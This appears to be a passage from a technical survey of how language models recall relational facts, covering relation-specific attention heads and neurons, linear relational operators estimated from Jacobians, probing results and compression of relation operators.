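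A larger model doesn't keep the two contributions so separate. In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attends only to the relation words, yet raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they stopped the relation words from drawing on the player's name, the head raised the scores of the same sports for every player. So information about the player must have reached the relation words earlier. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits than the one they described.

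Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, argue that recall works like running a function, with the subject as the input, the relation as the function body, and the object as the return value. They used a variant of causal tracing, based on noise and restoration, to locate the vectors for each part in Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, two open 32-layer models. The subject's vectors were in layers 0 to 14 at the subject tokens, the relation's were in layers 0 to 10 at the relation tokens, and the object's were in layers 15 to 31 at the last token.

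They then swapped vectors between prompts. For example, putting the relation vectors for "currency" into a prompt about the capital of France should give the euro. Across six relations and two word orders, swapping the relation gave the same answer as rewriting the prompt in 92% to 95% of cases. Swapping the subject did so in 92% to 97%, and swapping both in 89% to 93%.

These swaps show that the early vectors for the relation aren't tied to one subject, which matters for claim 3. But an early vector at the word "currency" is still close to the word itself, so swapping it is much like retyping the prompt. The model can still combine the relation and subject in any way over the next 21 layers. A model that only added votes would pass the same test, since the new vectors would bring in a different list of candidates. Calling the relation a function body is a reasonable summary of the inputs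 and outputs, but the experiment doesn't identify the function.

### Reading relations from a head's weights

$W_{VO}$ is a better candidate for a function because it is a fixed matrix in the model's weights, which the head applies to whatever it attends to. If one head's $W_{VO}$ mapped every country to its capital, a researcher could find that relation in the weights without running the model.

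Geva and colleagues had checked individual facts in this way. For 30.2% of the extractions they observed in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one attention head linked a token of the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the idea from facts to relations. For a source token $s$ and a target token $t$, they compute

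$$M_{s,t} = \mathbf{w}_t^\top W_{VO}\,\mathbf{e}_s,$$

where $\mathbf{e}_s$ is the input vector of $s$. This is the contribution formula again, with the attention weight set to 1 and the hidden state replaced by the token's input vector. The result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "France" shows how strongly the head would raise every other token if it attended to "France".

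Elhelo and Geva score a head against a relation using a list of pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). The score is the share of pairs in which the target is among the top entries of the source's row. They use the top 10 entries for most models and relations, and the top 25 for Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. A head scores 0.4 if the right capital is among those entries for 40 of 100 countries. They count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 0.15, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

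They applied this to 20 relations in six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B. The table leaves out what earlier layers do to a token, so they checked it against the heads' actual outputs on short prompts. For country to capital in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the two scores was 0.85. It was only 0.49 for product to company and 0.45 for work to location when the heads could attend to the whole prompt. In a separate test on GPT-2 and two Pythia models, correlations for multi-token names were mostly as high as for single-token names.

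A stronger test is to remove the heads that score highest for a relation. These are some results for Pythia 12B, given as the share of correct answers:

| Relation | Intact model | Random heads removed | Relation's heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 95% | 0% | 89% and 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 96% | 8% | 89% and 89% |
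| Object to superclass | 78% | 68% | 39% | 90% and 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 82% | 20% | 92% and 63% |

This model's recall of capitals therefore depends on a set of heads that a researcher can identify from the weights alone. The sentence table described earlier has no such component. Removing heads identified this way often has a smaller effect in Llama-3.1, but for 9 of 11 relations the effect is still larger than that of removing random heads and larger than the effect on other tasks.

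However, the set of heads can be large. Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads in Pythia 12B and found that relations are generally spread over many heads with very different scores. A single head also often handles several relations. The share of classified heads that work across categories, such as factual knowledge and translation, falls from 38% in GPT-2 to 11% in Llama-3.1 70B.

As controls, Elhelo and Geva chose only tasks that shared fewer than 15% of the removed heads. The results show that the damage isn't general, but this choice excludes the relations most likely to share a mechanism with the target. In Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that extracts a country's cities and currency along with its name. Such a head could score well on the country-to-capital relation even if it only made things associated with the country more likely. Relation heads and MLP layers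 would then have to narrow these down to the capital.

### Neurons tied to a relation

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched the MLP layers of the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 for relation-specific neurons. They used 12 relations, each with more than 300 facts, from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, and set aside 50 facts per relation for testing.

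A neuron here is one column of an MLP weight matrix, which produces a single number for each token. Liu and colleagues averaged this number over the prompt and measured how well it separated prompts for one relation from prompts for the others. For each relation, they kept the 3,000 neurons that did this best, about 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the smaller model. Most were in the middle layers.

They then set the output of those neurons to zero and tested the model on the 50 facts, whose subjects had not been used in the search. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. If the model stored each fact separately, as in the sentence table, switching off neurons found using some subjects wouldn't lower accuracy on others.

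But accuracy reached zero only for the country of a landmark in the 13B model. The number of neurons that matter also varies a lot between relations. In the 7B model, switching off just 50 neurons cut accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% with 50,000 switched off.

The neurons don't act as separate stores for separate facts either. Liu and colleagues took 103 questions that the 7B model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons off but not with 3,000 off. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of them, so most of the failures required switching off all 3,000. Facts the models still recalled with neurons off tended to appear more often in a large open text collection, although the difference was statistically significant only for the 13B model.

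Relations share some of these neurons. In the 7B model, "mother" and "father" share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, but their subject lists also contain many of the same people, so the overlap may partly reflect the subjects. Other pairs of relations have almost no subjects in common and still affect each other. Switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport harms answers about the athlete's playing position, but switching off the neurons for position doesn't harm answers about sport. Switching off the neurons for constellations lowers accuracy on the continents of landmarks in both models, perhaps because both relations involve location.

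Removing one relation's neurons can even improve answers about another. In the 7B model, accuracy on people's mothers improved after Liu and colleagues removed the neurons for any one of five other relations. Removing the neurons for chief executives slightly improved answers about company headquarters in both models. Some effects differed between the models. Removing the neurons for "country of landmark" improved answers about continents in the 7B model but worsened them in the 13B model. In a knowledge graph, deleting one relation would not change the others.

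A simpler explanation could also account for part of the result. Prompts for one relation share their wording, so a neuron that merely responds to "CEO" would be selected, and switching it off could make the question harder to process. Liu and colleagues partly address this by translating the test questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Switching off the neurons found with English prompts usually affected the answers to those questions too, so the neurons respond to more than English words. But they might detect which relation the prompt asks for rather than compute the object, and switching them off doesn't show which.

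### Which components reveal the relation

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) directly compared attention heads and MLP layers in four newer models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three from the Llama 3 family and one from Qwen3. They trained linear probes to identify the relation from the model's state just before it writes the object. The prompts were ordinary sentences with the entities blanked out, so their wording varied much more than a fixed template would. Each probe chose between five relations, so chance accuracy was 20%, and it was trained on five examples of each.

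| What the probe reads | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Each head's contribution, kept separate | 90–91% |
| Each head's contribution, passed on through the MLP | 88–91% |
| Whole attention output | 75–87% |
| Whole MLP state | 80–86% |
| Each head's contribution from the subject's last token only | 65% |

The low figure for the subject fits the earlier findings, because it means much of the information about the relation reaches the last position from other words. Keeping the heads separate helps in every model, which suggests that summing them blurs distinctions between relations. But separate heads also give the selection step far more numbers to choose from, which could account for part of the gain. Like any probe results, these complement the removal experiments but do not replace them.

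When choosing among all 16 relations, the probes did much better on some than on others. For Llama-3.1 8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". Precision was lower for relations with many possible objects and for relations whose subjects and objects tend to be linked in other ways too. It was higher when the probe relied on only a few heads. Characteristic words in the prompts could readily explain only 5% to 8% of the errors.

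Liu and colleagues similarly suspected that a relation with fewer distinct objects depends on fewer neurons. Both patterns would be expected if the heads and neurons mainly represent a relation's range of possible answers. There are only 88 constellations, so a few heads or neurons could make all of them more likely at once, but "part of" has no comparable list of answers.

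## The linear relation operator: how it is estimated and tested

Switching off heads or neurons can show which parts of a model a relation depends on, but not what function those parts compute together. Hernandez and colleagues instead asked whether a single matrix and offset could replace everything the model does between the subject's vector and the answer. If so, the model would at least behave as if it had the relation operator that claim 3 requires.

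### Deriving the operator from the model

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let $\mathbf{s}$ be the hidden state at "Davis" after an early or middle layer. Let $\mathbf{o}$ be the hidden state at the last position after the final layer. If the surrounding text $c$ stays fixed, the rest of the network is a function that takes $\mathbf{s}$ and returns $\mathbf{o}$:

$$\mathbf{o} = F(\mathbf{s}, c).$$

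This function runs through many attention and MLP layers, so it isn't linear. But any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point. Around the vector $\mathbf{s}_0$ of one musician,

$$F(\mathbf{s}, c) \approx F(\mathbf{s}_0, c) + J(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_0).$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the output changes with one coordinate of the subject's vector. Multiplying out gives a matrix and an offset:

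$$F(\mathbf{s}, c) \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}, \qquad W = J, \qquad \mathbf{b} = F(\mathbf{s}_0, c) - J\mathbf{s}_0.$$

Calculus guarantees this only near $\mathbf{s}_0$, whereas a relation operator must also work for musicians whose vectors are far away. If $F$ is roughly linear across all musicians, their Jacobians will be similar, and averaging will reduce the error in each. Hernandez and colleagues therefore average over eight examples:

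$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[F(\mathbf{s}_i, c_i) - J_i\mathbf{s}_i\right].$$

For each example, they put the other seven before the prompt as completed sentences, which makes the model more likely to continue with an instrument than with some other plausible word.

The researcher computes $W$ from the model's own derivatives, adjusting only a few settings, instead of training $W$ to give the right objects. This largely avoids the problem with fitted matrices, which can map 100 subjects to any 100 objects.

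One of those settings is a scaling factor $\beta$, because $W$ turned out to be too weak. Hernandez and colleagues compared the change in $F$ between two subjects with the change that $W$ predicts. The real change was about 2.5 times larger for the sports of athletes and 4.2 times larger for the capitals of countries. They attribute this to layer normalisation, the rescaling step in each layer, which removes information about the size of a vector. $W$ can then be right about the direction of a change and wrong about its size. The operator they use is

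$$\text{LRE}(\mathbf{s}) = \beta W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}.$$

Curvature alone can also make the slopes measured at the examples too shallow. The function $\tanh$ is S-shaped, with a slope of only 0.07 at both −2 and 2 but an average slope of 0.48 between them. Using the slope at either end to estimate the rise would underestimate it nearly sevenfold.

The size matters because it determines how much the answer depends on the subject. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use a version in which $\beta$ multiplies only the difference between the subject and the example subjects:

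$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[F(\mathbf{s}_i) + \beta J_i(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_i)\right].$$

The average of $F(\mathbf{s}_i)$ is the same for every subject. If $\beta$ is too small, this shared term dominates and the operator predicts much the same instrument for every musician.

### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the operator's top token matches the model's own top token, whether or not that token is correct. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model gets right, so in their results a matching token is also a correct one. In GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 43% over all relations with $\beta = 1$ and 59% with $\beta = 2.25$, the value they used for every relation. With $\beta = 0$, which leaves only the offset, it averaged 17%.

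A match doesn't show that the model uses the directions in $\mathbf{s}$ that $W$ picks out. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues changed the subject's vector and watched the output. Suppose Miles Davis has the vector $\mathbf{s}$ and leads to $\mathbf{o}$ (trumpet), while Cat Stevens has $\mathbf{s}'$ and leads to $\mathbf{o}'$ (guitar). If the operator holds for both, subtracting one equation from the other removes the offset:

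$$\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o} = \beta W(\mathbf{s}' - \mathbf{s}).$$

Multiplying both sides by $W^{-1}$ and dividing by $\beta$ gives the change that would turn Davis's vector into Stevens's. Hernandez and colleagues found that larger edits worked better, so they left out the division by $\beta$ and used

$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W^{-1}(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o}).$$

They add $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ to the vector at "Davis" and let the remaining layers run as usual. The edit succeeds if the model's top token becomes "guitar", and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

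The full inverse $W^{-1}$ works badly in practice. Any matrix combines a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation, and the sizes of the stretches are its singular values. Inverting the matrix means dividing by these values, so a singular value close to zero turns a small error in $\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o}$ into a large change in the subject's vector. Hernandez and colleagues therefore use a low-rank pseudoinverse, $W^\dagger$, which inverts only the largest singular values, usually between 60 and 240 of them, and ignores the rest.

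A made-up example with two coordinates shows the difference. Let $\beta = 1$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{b} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{s}_{\text{Davis}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{s}_{\text{Stevens}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The operator gives (2, 1.03) for Davis and (−2, 1.02) for Stevens. If the unembedding has the row (1, 0) for "trumpet" and (−1, 0) for "guitar", the prediction is "trumpet" for Davis and "guitar" for Stevens. Suppose the model's real output for Stevens is (−2, 1.12). The error of 0.1 doesn't affect the answer, but it makes $\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o}$ equal to (−4, 0.09).

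- The full inverse divides by 2 and by 0.01, which gives an edit of (−2, 9). Davis moves to (−1, 12), far from Stevens and perhaps from any vector that the later layers normally receive.
- The rank-one pseudoinverse divides the first coordinate by 2 and drops the second, which gives (−2, 0). Davis moves to (−1, 3), close to Stevens at (−1, 2).

### Results for 47 relations

The dataset covers facts, common sense, word forms and biases. For almost half of the 47 relations, faithfulness in GPT-J was over 60%. The range was very wide, as these examples show:

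| Relation | Distinct objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

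The last row shows the failure on chief executives mentioned earlier. A similar spread appears in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, where Rohweder and colleagues measured 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers, almost the same as in GPT-J.

Hernandez and colleagues compared the operator with simpler ways of getting from subject to object. One applied the unembedding directly to $\mathbf{s}$, as the logit lens does. Another, translation, added the average of $\mathbf{o} - \mathbf{s}$ to every subject. A third fitted a matrix to eight pairs by linear regression. The operator was more faithful than all of these in every category of relation. Its advantage over regression is less impressive than it sounds, because eight pairs barely constrain a matrix with millions of entries, while each Jacobian is a full matrix.

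The operator's faithfulness was much lower when it was applied to the input vector of the subject's last token, before any layer had enriched it. The operator therefore relies on information that early layers add. That information doesn't depend on the prompt being about the relation, since an operator estimated from full prompts did about as well on vectors from prompts that contained only the subject's name.

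Replacing Davis's vector outright with that of Cat Stevens gives a natural upper bound on how well the edits can work. In the plotted relations, the computed edit did about as well as this replacement at every layer. Writing the output vector for "guitar" directly into the subject's position had different results, so the edit doesn't work simply by placing the answer there.

Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost all relations. An edit needs only the direction from one object to another, whereas faithfulness requires the right object to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. The two scores had a correlation of 0.84 across relations. This somewhat overstates how well they agree, because Hernandez and colleagues chose $\beta$ to make the two scores agree and chose each relation's layer and rank to maximise causality. When they chose layer and rank for faithfulness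 instead, the correlation was 0.74.

How well the operator works depends heavily on the layer its input comes from. For "plays the sport of", it works on vectors from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but its faithfulness drops sharply after that. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that late layers erase facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word, which after "Lionel Messi" in such a prompt is "plays". They tested this with prompts in which the sport directly follows the name and found no late drop, as their explanation predicts. Edits in late layers also fail, even when they replace the whole vector, probably because attention heads have already copied information about the original subject to other positions.

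### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues also used the operator to read facts out of hidden states. Their attribute lens works like the logit lens, but it first applies the operator for a chosen relation to the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, so it shows likely objects of that relation instead of likely next tokens:

$$W_U\,(\beta W_r\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_r).$$

In the text "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports gives basketball and the lens for universities gives Princeton. Both are right, since Bradley played basketball at Princeton before becoming a senator. The logit lens can't show these facts, because neither word is a likely next word.

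They then tried the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J give a wrong answer. Some prompts contained a false statement twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", followed by the beginning of the same sentence. Others contained the false statement once, with an instruction to repeat it exactly. Each kind had 11,891 prompts, all about facts that GPT-J gets right without the misleading text.

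| Prompt | Right answer first: model | Right answer first: lens | Right answer in top three: model | Right answer in top three: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement repeated | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat it | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

The lens reads the last mention of "England", where the link to London is evidently still present. This is good evidence for claim 2, and it shows that an operator estimated from ordinary sentences still works in quite different ones. The lens recovers what the model would normally answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so this result doesn't make it a lie detector.

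### What the scores leave out

The scores include only facts that the model states correctly. GPT-J correctly named the mothers of about 183 of the 994 people in the dataset, so the 14% faithfulness for that relation is based on fewer than a fifth of them.

Both scores also check only the first token of the object. The 69 universities in the dataset have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J, because so many names begin with "University of". In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that the model's answer begins with "University" for 54 of 91 people. An operator that returned "University" for everyone would be 59% faithful without distinguishing any of them. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives a similar reason for preferring causality, which is that faithfulness can be high when a model keeps predicting the same token.

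Rohweder and colleagues choose the layer and $\beta$ separately for each relation. They acknowledge that they do so on the same subjects they score, which may make the scores too high. The best $\beta$ also varies a lot between studies. Hernandez and colleagues found it to be 2.25, while Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, found it to be 7 for the same model with different relations. If $F$ were exactly linear, $\beta$ would always be 1.

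### When a translation or a matrix is enough

The operator has a matrix and an offset, and some relations seem to depend mainly on one of them. Xia and Kalita dropped the offset and used $W\mathbf{s}$ alone in GPT-J. For 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, faithfulness fell only from 95% to 90%. For other relations, it fell from 61% to 40%. Adding a fixed vector to the subject, with no matrix, failed on the word-form relations.

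The relation between things and their colours showed the opposite pattern. In tests of Llama-7B in several languages, the full operator reached 70% for this relation, the matrix alone reached 19%, and adding just the offset to the subject's vector reached 45%. Much of the operator's success here may come from making colour words more likely, whatever the thing is.

Some evidence also suggests that models sometimes use a translation themselves. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, applied the logit lens to the last position while GPT-2 Medium answered a question about Poland's capital. "Poland" was the top token at layers 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" was the top token from layer 19 on. The MLP at layer 19 added a vector that seemed to turn the representation of a country into that of its capital.

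To see whether that vector would work elsewhere, they took it from the Poland prompt and used it to replace the MLP outputs in the last few layers while the model processed a different text. This text was a meaningless repeating list that led the model to expect "China" and never mentioned capitals. With the vector in place, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all the countries, the right capital became the top token in 21.3% of cases, and its average rank improved from about tenth to third. Similar vectors put the right word first in 53.5% of cases for capitalising a word and 7.8% for forming the past tense. In GPT-J, the effect was strong only for capitalisation.

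This looks like TransE's rule, $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{r} \approx \mathbf{o}$, and it may share TransE's weakness with relations in which many subjects share an object, such as nationality. The sequence of country first and answer later didn't appear for these relations, but that evidence is indirect because it doesn't test the effect of adding a vector. The finding by Merullo and colleagues doesn't contradict the poor results that Hernandez and colleagues got with translation. Hernandez and colleagues' translation had to cover everything from the subject's position to the final output, whereas Merullo and colleagues' vector acts late, after the model has brought "Poland" to the last position.

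### Running the operator in reverse to find concepts

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the inverted operator to find a direction for each pair of relation and object, such as "located in the country of France". They take the average vector for the object, subtract the offset and apply the pseudoinverse:

$$\mathbf{v}_o = W^\dagger(\bar{\mathbf{o}} - \mathbf{b}),$$

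and then scale the result to length 1. A city's vector should point more strongly along the direction for its own country than along any other. To change the model's answer, they subtract the direction for the old country and add the one for the new country at every layer.

Because they don't need to predict a token directly, they can take the object's vector from an earlier layer and average over all its tokens. In Llama-2 7B, using layer 21 instead of the final layer (with all of the object's tokens instead of the first) raised accuracy from 74% to 81%. They compared their directions with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, and with the plain average of the subjects' vectors for each object:

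| Method | Llama-2: accuracy | Llama-2: causality | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT-J: causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted operator | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Support vector machine | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Averaged subject vectors | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

Their causality score is more lenient than that of Hernandez and colleagues because it requires only that the new object become more likely than the old one, not that it become the top token. The accuracy advantage on GPT-J was not statistically significant.

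One of their side experiments bears on whether a relation is separable from its facts. They estimated $W$ from a single example and used it to find the direction for one object. Accuracy was 31% when the example had that same object and 69% when it had a different one. They don't know why the same object does so badly. Still, if each fact had its own unrelated readout, a $W$ estimated from a city in China would be of little use for finding the direction for France.

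The method needs several subjects per object, so it has to leave out relations in which every subject has a different object. It also counts correct guesses as facts the model holds. GPT-J gives "Clint Eastwood" as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood, so a correct answer for a real Eastwood doesn't show that the model holds the fact.

### Linearity and the model's predictions

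Two models can make identical predictions with different internal vectors. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a relation could be linear in one such model but not in the other.

Here $\mathbf{f}(x)$ is the final hidden state after the text $x$, and $\mathbf{g}(y)$ is the unembedding row of token $y$. The probability of $y$ depends only on the products $\mathbf{f}(x)^\top\mathbf{g}(y)$. Multiplying every $\mathbf{f}(x)$ by an invertible matrix $M$ and every $\mathbf{g}(y)$ by the transpose of $M^{-1}$ leaves these products unchanged. If the $\mathbf{f}(x)$ vectors and the $\mathbf{g}(y)$ vectors each span the whole space (the diversity condition), any other model with the same predictions and vector dimension must have $\tilde{\mathbf{f}}(x) = M\mathbf{f}(x)$ for some such $M$.

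Now let $s$ be a subject and $sq$ the subject followed by a question about it. Suppose the relation is linear in the first model, so that $\mathbf{f}(sq) = A\mathbf{f}(s) + \mathbf{a}$ for every $s$. Then in the second model,

$$\tilde{\mathbf{f}}(sq) = M\left(A\mathbf{f}(s) + \mathbf{a}\right) = MAM^{-1}\,\tilde{\mathbf{f}}(s) + M\mathbf{a}.$$

This is also linear, with a different matrix. The relation is therefore linear either in all models that make these predictions or in none. Marconato and colleagues prove this more generally, for vectors of different lengths and without the diversity condition. In this more general case, the linear relation must involve only the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions, because the other parts can be distorted in any way.

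The theorem applies only to models that share a vocabulary and make identical predictions for every possible text, conditions that separately trained models don't meet. It also concerns final hidden states, whereas Hernandez and colleagues start from a middle layer, and it doesn't establish that any particular relation is linear.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested a version of this definition with a probe. They ask the model a question about a sentence, such as what tense it is in, and record the probabilities of the possible answers. The probe then has to predict these probabilities from the hidden state for the sentence without the question. It is a linear map followed by a softmax, and training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

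$$\sum_y p(y \mid s, q)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid s, q)}{\hat{p}(y \mid s)},$$

where $p$ is the model's distribution and $\hat{p}$ the probe's. The divergence is zero when the two are equal. It is a stricter measure than faithfulness, which looks only at the top answer. These are the results for layer 16 of Llama-3.1 8B, with a control probe trained on shuffled hidden states:

| Question | Match with the model's top answer (F1): probe | F1: control | KL divergence: probe | KL divergence: control |
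|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (20 options) | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.04 |
| Tense (3 options) | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Fact or opinion | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| True or false | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

The smaller Gemma-2 2B did worse on language, with an F1 of 0.62. On fact or opinion, it gave nearly the same answer to everything, so that test is almost meaningless for this model.

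Valer and colleagues also ran the Jacobian method, which came close to the probe only for true or false. They conclude that it misses some linear relations. The comparison isn't quite even, because the methods used different prompts and the probe trained on thousands of sentences, while each Jacobian estimate used five examples. The probe is much faster, though, taking about 40 minutes per relation for all layers, while the Jacobian method takes 30 minutes for a single layer.

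These results mainly support claim 2 of the graph hypothesis. The probe learns a separate set of weights for each answer, so it couldn't name an object that wasn't on its list. Its questions are also about properties of whole sentences, and an answer such as "past tense" is very different from the name of a chief executive. Each question has at most 20 possible answers.

### Whether the model stores the operator

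$W$ summarises how the output of all the remaining layers changes with the subject's vector, given a prompt that already names the relation. Any smooth function can be summarised this way, so the evidence doesn't show that GPT-J has a matrix for capitals somewhere in its weights, even though the operator for capitals matches GPT-J on 88% of countries.

The facts themselves must come from outside the operator. A model's early layers might, for example, look up each musician in a list and add a "trumpet" or "tuba" direction to the name's vector. Later layers would then copy that direction to the output whenever the prompt asks about instruments. A linear operator would fit this model perfectly, but it would describe only how the model reads out facts, which are stored as separate entries in the list. The poor results on input vectors, before enrichment, are what such a model would produce.

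The readout may not be specific to the relation either. If the subject and relation add separately to each token's score, as in much of the recall that Chughtai and colleagues traced, then one matrix could serve every relation and only the offset would change. To test a readout without the relation, Rohweder and colleagues averaged Jacobians from the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answers to specific questions. Over 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the usual relation-specific operators. So linearity seems to depend largely on what the subject's vector already makes prominent.

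The neutral readout can't replace the operators, though. It put the right capital among its top five tokens for only 42% of countries, while the operator for capitals gave the model's own top answer for 87.5%. The operator's matrix, its offset, or both must therefore contribute information specific to the relation.

Two findings favour a general procedure over a collection of separate readouts. Hernandez and colleagues changed the model's answers with their edits, so the directions that $W$ identifies affect the later layers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports that operators estimated from examples the model gets wrong work as well as those estimated from examples it gets right. That makes sense if $W$ captures how the model responds to a kind of question, independently of the particular facts.

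Under the conditions of Marconato and colleagues' theorem, the same relations are linear in any two models that make the same predictions, even if one looks up each fact separately and the other computes it with a shared matrix. Distinguishing two such models therefore requires evidence beyond linearity, from the weights or from interventions inside the model.

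## Whether the operators encode relations or shared properties

An operator estimated from examples of one relation may not be specific to that relation. For instance, an operator that maps capital cities to countries and one that maps foods to countries may both just extract the associated country. Only the researcher's labels would then distinguish the two relations, which would not be enough to support claim 3.

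### Applying each operator to other relations

Christ and colleagues tested this with a method they call cross-evaluation. They applied the operator for each relation $i$ to the subjects of every relation $j$ and recorded

$$F_{ij} = \text{share of subjects of } j \text{ for which } W_i\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}_i \text{ gives the right object for } j.$$

For the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues, this makes a grid of 2,209 scores, with each operator's score on its own relation along the diagonal. The "right object" here is the true one, even if the model would answer differently, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the faithfulness scores of Hernandez and colleagues.

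In GPT-J, most operators did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one. The 47 relations have little in common, so Christ and colleagues built a second set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. The new grid of scores had clear blocks. For example, the operators for a landmark's country and a language's country worked on each other's subjects, as did those for the antonyms of adjectives and of nouns. Scores were zero between relations with no property in common. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B had similar blocks. Christ and colleagues conclude that the operators extract coarse properties and don't encode individual relations.

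Some of the blocks have less interesting explanations. The operators for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a character trait all scored around 0.65 on one another's subjects. But these relations have only two possible objects, "man" and "woman", so always giving the more common one would score at least 0.5. Another block contains relations as different as "theorem named after mathematician" and "chip manufactured by company". In both, the subject's name contains the answer, so the operator only has to copy it. The operator for a word's first letter also works for superlatives, probably because a superlative often begins with the same token as its adjective and the test checks only the first token.

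Other results don't fit the shared-property idea well. Christ and colleagues expected all the gender relations to form one block, but they split into two, one for roles such as occupations and one for people's names. The age relations, which include the name for an animal's young (sheep, young animal, lamb) and the age at which a famous person died, formed no block. So "gender" and "age" aren't single properties that one operator can read from any subject. What the operators share seems to depend on the kind of subject and the list of possible objects.

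If every operator in the country block extracted the same property equally well, the diagonal wouldn't be so strong, because no operator would have an advantage on its own subjects. That advantage could come from the relation, or just from estimating and testing the operator on the same kind of subject, such as landmarks. Cross-evaluation can't distinguish these explanations because a landmark is usually associated with only one country, so any operator that extracts that country gives the right answer, whatever relation it represents.

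### Fitting 47 matrices into under a million numbers

GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so one operator's matrix has about 16.8 million entries and 47 matrices have about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced them all with a tensor network, which builds each matrix from shared parts:

$$W_r = P_o\left(\sum_{k} c_k(r)\,T_k\right)P_s.$$

$P_s$ compresses the subject's vector to a shorter one, and $P_o$ expands the result back to full length. Every relation uses the same few small matrices $T_k$ between these two steps. Only the weights $c_k(r)$ depend on the relation, and the network computes them from a vector for that relation. With eight 100-by-100 matrices, for example, the whole network has 931,968 parameters.

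Networks with fewer than a million parameters gave the right object more often than operators computed with the Jacobian method, whose accuracy averaged 0.41. The comparison favors the networks, because Christ and colleagues trained them on the right objects, while the Jacobian method only averages the model's derivatives. The networks also beat a fairer baseline in which a separate low-rank matrix for each relation was trained on the same objects.

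The network did less well on subjects left out of training, where it did at least as well as always guessing a relation's most common object in 34 of the 47 relations. For the set of 79, it averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for that guessing strategy. Memorisation could therefore account for part of the fit, but probably not all of it. When Christ and colleagues replaced the subjects' and objects' vectors with random ones, small networks couldn't even learn the training examples.

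Shared properties explain only some of the compression, because most of the original 47 operators compress well together even though they aren't interchangeable. Perhaps much of each matrix performs a step common to all relations, such as converting vectors from a middle layer's coordinates to the last layer's. Only a small part of each operator would then be specific to its relation.

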